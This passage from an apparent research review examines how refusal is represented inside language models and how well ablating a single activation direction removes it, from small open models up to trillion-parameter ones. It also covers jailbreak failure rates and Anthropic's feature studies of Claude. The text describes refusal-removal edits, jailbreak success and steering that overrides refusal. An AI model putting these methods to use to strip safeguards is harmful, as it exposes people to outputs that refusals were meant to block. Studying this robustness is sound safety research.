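- safe and rewritten text plus example refusals
- all of these measures together

Each version answered 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the researchers ablated one direction, and ChatGPT-5 judged whether each response was a refusal. The version with rewritten passages refused the most harmful prompts before ablation but lost many of those refusals afterwards. Adding tags or example refusals reduced this loss, and the version with every measure lost the least. Since all six versions have the same number of parameters, the differences must come from their training data or from random variation.

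Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safety based on a single signal, including refusal-only training, is fragile. None of their six versions relied only on refusals for safety, so the experiment did not test that part of the conclusion. With 50 harmful prompts, the standard error of a refusal rate can reach 7 percentage points.

A larger doubt is that a model could seem robust in this test because the ablated direction was wrong. As they describe it, they subtracted each group's mean from its activations before looking for the direction of greatest variation. That removes the difference between harmful and harmless prompts that difference-in-means relies on. Suppose harmful prompts sit at (5, 2) and (5, −2), harmless ones at (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the model refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 3. Subtracting the group means leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2) in both groups, so the direction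 of greatest variation is (0, 1). Ablating it leaves the first coordinate of harmful prompts at 5, so the model still refuses them.

The results for other models suggest that the ablation procedure may have missed the refusal direction at least once. It removed many refusals from GLM-4 and Llama 3.3 but none from Qwen3, whereas Halloran cut refusals in Qwen3 4B by 61 points by removing one direction. The ranking of the six SmolLM2 versions may still be right, since the procedure weakened refusals in several of them. But the ranking could reflect how well the procedure found each version's refusal direction as much as how robust the refusals were.

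### Identical training with a different random seed

Even two models with the same size, data and safety training don't end up the same. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 75 pre-trained 1B models. Another team had trained three on each of 25 datasets, using different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. Chang's team gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, producing 150 chat models.

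Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get past refusal) 20 times. The team calculated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, then correlated these rates between pairs of models:

- For two models from the same pre-training run, the average correlation was 0.984.
- For two models from different runs on the same dataset, it was 0.811.
- For two models from different datasets, it was 0.779.

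Which jailbreaks worked therefore depended much more on the individual pre-training run than on the data. Repeating a run with the same seed on different hardware raised the correlation only to 0.844, so tiny numerical differences during training can produce a noticeably different model. Replacing the safety data with other public datasets hardly changed the pattern. The pattern also held at 150 and 300 million parameters, though only for one dataset.

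The dataset accounted for 49% of the variation between models in their average failure rate, the pre-training run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. Comparing two datasets using one model from each would still have ranked them in the wrong order in 23.4% of cases.

This gives a rough noise floor for size comparisons, which usually have only one model at each size. In the experiment, a single model's average failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 points. The difference between two single models then has a standard error of about 4.9 points (√2 × 3.44), so a gap of less than about 10 points could easily come from differences between pre-training runs alone.

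These figures are for jailbreak prompts, not ablation, so the noise in ablation results could be larger or smaller. If it were the same, it would add little to the 9.2 points that come from repeating the search for an edit:

√(9.2² + 3.44²) ≈ 9.8

Most of the uncertainty in a single ablation result would then come from the search, which researchers can repeat with little compute. Repeating the pre-training run takes far more. Chang and colleagues cite another team's ten 7B runs, each of which took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours. Nobody is likely to repeat a 70B run several times to measure how much refusals vary between runs.

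The seed results also weaken the evidence from SmolLM2. If each of its six versions comes from a single pre-training run, some of the differences between them could be due to chance. This is less of a problem for Labunets's fine-tuning experiment because all its copies started from the same trained model.

The judge is another source of error. Chang and colleagues used WildGuard, which also scored the five release pairs and Labunets's experiments. They first measured an average failure rate of 53%, then revised it to 28% after checking a sample of WildGuard's labels, because it misses many refusals of jailbreak prompts. WildGuard may be more accurate on plain requests, but no published work has checked it against human labels on answers from edited models.

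### What refusal depends on in four models

Models of nearly the same size can also differ in the information that triggers a refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compares OLMo-3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For the three smaller models, the author copied activations from one matched request to the other, but only along a set of directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. He then measured how much of the full effect this reproduced.

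In OLMo-3, copying these moral directions transferred 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgements but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction transferred 33% of the effect on refusal. In Llama, the moral directions transferred 79% of the effect on moral judgements and 85% of the effect on refusal. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a narrow sense of harm in OLMo-3 and on a broader moral assessment in Llama. In Qwen, the moral directions transferred 54% of the effect on refusal, but there were too few pairs of requests to draw a conclusion.

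Ablating the refusal direction also affected moral judgement differently in the two models, which both have 7 to 8 billion parameters. OLMo-3's accuracy on moral questions fell only from 0.75 to 0.73, while Llama's fell from 0.75 to 0.60. Ablating random directions in Llama left accuracy at about 0.75, so the drop was specific to refusal. One explanation is that refusal and moral judgement share more mechanisms in Llama than in OLMo-3.

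Refusal in OLMo-3 is also spread across many attention heads but easy to ablate. The head that contributed most supplied about 12% of the refusal signal, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Yet ablating one direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero.

The author also measured how many dimensions the activations occupy at the token where the model starts its answer. The participation ratio does this using λ, the variance along each principal component:

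PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one component, and k if it is spread equally over k of them. It was 14.7 in OLMo-3, 8.6 in Qwen, 10.2 in Llama and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B. The largest model is in the middle of the range. The ratio reflects all activity at that token, not just refusal, so these values show only that the space available for the decision doesn't grow steadily with size.

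### GPT-OSS-20B

GPT-OSS-20B seems to resist the ablation of a single direction, although it has less than a third as many parameters as Qwen 72B, where one direction was enough. The optimisation-based edit works better than directional ablation on this model, according to an unreviewed note by the edit's developer. If refusal in GPT-OSS-20B is distributed, its size can't be the reason.

The more likely reason is that the model reasons at length before it answers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that the model refused all 7 harmless requests tested when its reasoning was made to start with an argument that the request was harmful. When the argument was instead that a harmful request was harmless, the model answered 6 of 10 requests that it normally refused, and 5 of 10 in a repeat test. These samples are small, but they suggest that the model can still change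 its decision while it reasons.

The refusal direction changes between the end of the request and the reasoning. Its cosine similarity to the harm direction was 0.98 at the end of the request, partly because the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts, and 0.49 during the reasoning. Ablating the direction from the request might therefore miss much of what the model uses to refuse later.

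However, Marbut and colleagues raised attack success in the same model to at least 66% by steering it away from refusal, also with one direction. Steering and ablation can give different results on one model, so this doesn't contradict the ablation finding outright, but it makes GPT-OSS-20B a firm example of distributed refusal only for ablation.

GPT-OSS-20B differs from the three smaller models in size, developer, architecture and style of reasoning. A better test would train two versions of the same base model, one to reason before answering and one to answer directly. Halloran's pairs come close to this. The reasoning models in those pairs lost fewer refusals, but they also refused far less to begin with.

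### Refusal wording and size

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that the larger Qwen3 model apologised far more often than the smaller one when refusing, while the wording of refusals hardly changed with size in Llama. The two Llama models differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, less than the 3.0 points by which results changed when the researchers collected answers to the same prompts a second time. The Qwen3 difference was 8.7 points, well above that variation.

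Developers' choices seem to matter more than size here too. Both Llama models mostly gave a short stock refusal with no reason, in 77% of refusals at 8B and 68% at 70B. In the study, OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 in at most 4%.

The link between refusal wording and refusal geometry remains untested, because neither the wording study nor Labunets measured openings and activations together across several model sizes. If the larger Qwen3 model opens more of its refusals with the same apology, Labunets's results would predict a lower stable rank and easier ablation. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* found the opposite trend in Qwen3, with ablation getting harder between 1.7B and 14B, though it didn't test the 32B model. The apology rate is also a poor measure of how similar the openings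 are, because Labunets's theory concerns only the first token, and "I'm sorry" and "I can't" both start with "I".

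## What has been published about refusal inside the largest and closed models

The largest open models have hundreds of billions of parameters and need more hardware than most researchers have. Outsiders can access closed models only through the developer's interface. A short search of preprint archives and the web on 4 December 2026 found no study comparing refusal inside closed models of different sizes. It found only one study, by Hadetskyi and colleagues on cybersecurity refusals, that edits refusal in several open models above 200 billion parameters. The search may have missed other relevant studies.

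### Open models above 200 billion parameters

Five of the 24 models in that study have more than 200 billion parameters. All five are mixture-of-experts models, and each comes from a different developer.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 22B | Resistant |
| GLM-4.7 | 355B | 32B | Partly susceptible |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B | 17B | Partly susceptible |
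| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | Susceptible |
| Kimi K2 | about 1T | 32B | Susceptible |

Among these five models, refusals get easier to remove as total size grows. Randomly assigned tiers would produce this order once in 30 tries, so this is weak evidence of a trend, and differences between the developers' training could produce the same order. The paper's text also conflicts with its inventory on two of the models. The text calls GLM-4.7 fully resistant and describes Llama 4 Maverick's safety as collapsing in every domain, while the inventory puts both in the middle tier. The order is the same under either classification.

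A low starting refusal rate doesn't explain Kimi K2's modest 22.8-point drop. The model refused 88% of the cybercrime requests from public benchmarks before the edit and 51% afterwards. Across all 360 benchmark prompts, the drop is about 20 points, so the tier score seems to average in subjects that the edit was meant to spare. Hadetskyi and colleagues also mention public "uncensored" versions of Kimi K2 that refuse only 0% to 20% of requests across all domains. Refusals can therefore be removed at a trillion parameters, but a low refusal rate doesn't show how many directions an edit had to remove.

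Research on DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models mostly concerns their behaviour. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) evaluates the safety of DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from their answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, and that R1 had not undergone extensive safety training. The two models are the same size, and the result fits Halloran's finding that much smaller reasoning models refuse less than their non-reasoning counterparts.

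*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) looks inside R1, but it examines whether a word's meaning affects which experts process it, rather than refusal. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, the study of a 320-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, concerns the removal of refusals, but it covers only one model and so can't show a trend with size.

The search found no study of refusal inside Llama 3.1 405B. It would be the most useful open model for extending the existing comparisons, because it is dense and Armstrong and colleagues have already tested refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

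### A harm feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The published work on closed models comes from Anthropic, which can examine its own models' activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer. An autoencoder approximates an activation x as a sum of learned directions:

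x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Most of the f values are zero for any given token. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active at once.

Unlike difference-in-means, this method doesn't require researchers to sort prompts into harmful and harmless ones. To find features involved in a refusal, the team estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's preference for one next word over another. In one example, a user asked how to make an illegal drug and the answer began with "I". The feature that contributed most to the next word, "cannot", was a general harm feature also active on texts about credit-card theft, slurs and violence.

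This resembles the starting hypothesis of Arditi's team that many kinds of harmful request activate one intermediate feature. But the evidence here comes from a single prompt, and a large estimated contribution doesn't establish that the model would comply without the feature.

The team did intervene on a feature for scam emails. Forcing it to be highly active could make the model write a scam email it would ordinarily refuse. Strongly activating a topic feature can therefore override refusal without anyone intervening on a refusal direction.

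For a few features, Templeton and colleagues also built a simpler direction by subtracting activations on negative examples from activations on positive ones. In most cases, adding that direction didn't change behaviour as expected, even where steering with the feature worked. The team typically looked for features with only a handful of prompts, whereas Arditi and colleagues averaged over 256, so this result isn't good evidence that difference vectors stop working in larger models.

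### Several dozen refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. They replaced its MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, spread across all the layers, then traced which features led to a particular output word. Because Claude's refusals usually begin with "I", they traced refusals back from that word.

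In one example, Haiku declined to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. It would write one for either product alone, so the refusal required combining two harmless facts.

Lindsey and colleagues traced 200 harmful prompts and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen features consistently influenced refusals and were strongly connected to one another. Their output directions formed loose groups by meaning. The team interprets this grouping as a sign that refusal is "more complicated than a single linear binary classifier" and considers it consistent with refusal cones.

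However, the number of features can differ from the number of dimensions, because a large dictionary can split one broad feature into several narrow ones. A bigger dictionary could therefore give a higher count for the same model. Suppressing refusal may not require removing dozens of directions either. In the smaller models with 11 distinct refusal directions, ablating a single direction computed from all 11 kinds was enough to remove most refusals. Lindsey's team did not run that test on Haiku.

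Some of the features responded to particular dangers, such as software backdoors, mostly in ordinary text. These activated more general features that responded to many kinds of harmful request, typically in a conversation between a person and an assistant. Dictionaries trained only on pre-training data contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about separate harms in pre-training, and that fine-tuning connects them to a general signal that triggers refusal.

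The small OLMo models also seem to acquire most of their refusal direction in post-training, so a production model and much smaller open ones may acquire refusal in broadly the same way.

### One control for withheld answers

In a later note on the same model in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a single switch for refusal. Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their test questions, each with two possible answers. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

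Haiku still seemed to represent the right answer, since a "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. The failure occurred in the attention heads that normally copy the correct option forward. A feature the team calls "refuse and redirect" interacted with harm-related features and lowered these heads' attention to the correct option. Suppressing this feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

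Suppressing the main harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not work reliably. Making the wrong answer look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, but the team had to intervene earlier and at more layers. They suggest that Haiku may assess harm across many layers, while the later refuse-and-redirect signal is compact enough to disable at a single layer. OLMo-3 7B showed a similar combination.

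Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. It concerns withheld answers to multiple-choice questions, not ordinary refusals. They found similar interactions when users described medical symptoms or asked for help with fraud, but did not report running the same steering test on those cases.

### What the tracing method misses

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are successes. The method also treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, although they can matter for refusal. In one test, Haiku began to answer a disguised harmful request and refused only when it reached a new sentence. Suppressing the features that mark a new sentence made Haiku refuse directly if the team froze the attention patterns, but let it continue answering if they did not. The method therefore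 could not trace an important part of this refusal.

Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refusal they could not explain. When a prompt spelled out the word "bomb" letter by letter, Haiku refused a harmless question about how to detect a bomb. They traced the harmful-request features back mostly to error terms, the part of Haiku's activity that the replacement model does not reproduce.

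An incomplete method is a particular problem when comparing models of different sizes. If the replacement model reproduces a large model less accurately than a small one, more of the large model's refusal signal would end up in the error terms. The large model could then appear to have fewer refusal features, or a less organised mechanism, even if both models refuse in the same way.

### Why the Claude studies can't be compared by size

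Anthropic withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet for safety and competitive reasons, and Lindsey's team describe Haiku only as lightweight, so nobody outside the company can compare either model's size with those of Llama or Qwen models. Even which of the two is larger is uncertain, because Haiku is a later release and labels such as "lightweight" and "medium-sized" are not parameter counts. The two studies also used different methods on different parts of the network. The Sonnet study examined a single middle layer, while the Haiku study covered the MLPs in every layer.

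Anthropic could compare refusal across model sizes. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, applied the method to an 18-layer model before it was used on Haiku. In a post about how Claude handles several languages, Anthropic reports that larger models share a greater proportion of their circuitry between languages. A similar comparison of refusal would need models that had all learned to refuse in the same way, which a comparison of language processing doesn't require.

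Anthropic's system cards for new models also report work on the models' internals. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes experiments with interpretability methods, including the same kind of tracing, as part of its alignment assessment. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has a section on white-box evidence, meaning evidence from inside the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws on that work, and the features it cites concern concealment, manipulation and attempts to avoid suspicion.

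These questions concern whether a model misbehaves on its own initiative, which may matter more to a developer assessing a new model than how it refuses requests. The cards do report refusal behaviour. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports very low rates of refusing harmless prompts in several policy areas. Such rates could stay the same between models even if the mechanism behind them changed completely.

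### The cost of looking inside a very large model

Researchers can download the weights of open models, but the largest ones are still expensive to study. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one graphics processor. Kimi K2's weights take up more than 1.1 terabytes, about the combined memory of the eight data-centre processors that Hadetskyi's team used. Standard software for running such models quickly also doesn't expose middle-layer activations, so researchers need additional tools to record them.

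Finding a direction and editing a model nevertheless takes fairly little computation once the hardware is available. All the experiments on the 24 models took about 600 processor-hours, or 75 hours on one machine with eight processors. Cost therefore explains the lack of academic studies better than it explains the lack of publications from companies that already run these models.

Sparse autoencoders are a different matter. An autoencoder stores two numbers for every combination of feature and residual-stream dimension, one for reading the activation and one for rebuilding it. For a residual stream 8,192 wide, as in Llama 3 70B, a dictionary the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet would need

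2 × 33.5 million × 8,192 ≈ 550 billion parameters

That is nearly eight times as many as the model itself has, and it covers a single layer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* attributes its limited range of models and layers to the cost of training autoencoders and the lack of existing ones for larger models.

Most new work still uses small models, including two studies from November 2026. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses models with 8 billion parameters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests the effect of scale by comparing Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It found little difference between the two but a large one between them and a Llama model, which it attributed to model family and post-training rather than scale. However, this is a weak test of scale because the larger Qwen model is only 2.4 times the size of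 the smaller one.

### Uncertain edits at frontier scale

In a July 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, Hadley calls abliteration at frontier scale "uncertain" and says that it often degrades the model. According to Hadley, nobody outside the developers knows whether the newest large releases resist it, and no major open-weight release is known to have come with a published test of this. Hadley thinks a competent team could answer the question in a few weeks.

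The evidence for degradation at that scale is weaker than his wording suggests. He cites Wollschläger and colleagues, whose largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Hadetskyi and colleagues, who found little damage. In the second study, the share of correct answers on the knowledge test MMLU fell by 0.028 in DeepSeek-V3 and changed by no more than 0.006 in any other model. However, Hadetskyi and colleagues edited at most 30% of the layers, and a multiple-choice test might not detect damage to long answers or judgement.

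An edit's side effects can distort measurements of refusal as well as make the model less useful. *Steering Language Model Refusal* (2024) cites work by Durmus and colleagues in which steering features of Claude 3 Sonnet reduced social bias but also lowered performance. If an edit meant to reduce refusal also damages a model, the model may refuse less partly because it produces nonsense or misunderstands requests. If researchers weaken the edit to avoid damage, the remaining refusals may reflect the weaker edit rather than the model's robustness. This trade-off could vary with model size, so a fair comparison across sizes would have to hold the damage constant.

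When an edit fails to remove refusal, researchers also have a harder time finding out what refusal depends on. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tested this in smaller models by changing activations along a few directions. It could not run the same causal test on GPT-OSS-20B, because it found no single direction whose ablation removed refusal, and had to rely on correlations. If larger models also resist such edits, the experiments that would explain why may not work on them either.

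### How far the size ladders reach

The table compares the range of sizes in several earlier studies with the distance from each study's largest model to one trillion parameters.

| Study and family | Sizes | Increase within the study | Further increase to 1T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon, Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 7B | 14-fold | 143-fold |
| Wollschläger and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | 1.5B to 14B | 9-fold | 71-fold |
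| Ali and colleagues, Llama 2 | 7B to 70B | 10-fold | 14-fold |
| Arditi and colleagues, Qwen | 1.8B to 72B | 40-fold | 14-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the largest model in which Wollschläger's team studied refusal cones and a trillion-parameter model is almost twice the range of model sizes they studied. For Arditi's Qwen models, the gap is about 70% of the range. Hadley mentions a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 39 times as many as Qwen 72B. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), Kwon's preprint, reports a test on a 14B model and says that "frontier scale is untested".

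The prediction also depends on which model family is extrapolated, even among Alibaba's Qwen models. The flat trend in first-generation Qwen suggests that ablating one direction might still be enough to suppress refusal at a trillion parameters, while the steep decline in Qwen3 suggests that it would do almost nothing.

Parameter count may also be the wrong scale for extrapolating to mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2's active parameter count is within the range that Arditi and colleagues tested. Developers can add experts without making the residual stream wider or the network deeper. If the number of refusal directions depends on width, as Wollschläger's team suggests, a trillion-parameter model with a narrow stream could have fewer refusal directions than a dense model a tenth of its size.

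Results from models of up to 72 billion parameters show that a large chat model can have a single direction that controls refusal of plain harmful requests. Whether a larger model will have one is uncertain, because even at 4 to 32 billion parameters, models of similar size have given opposite results.
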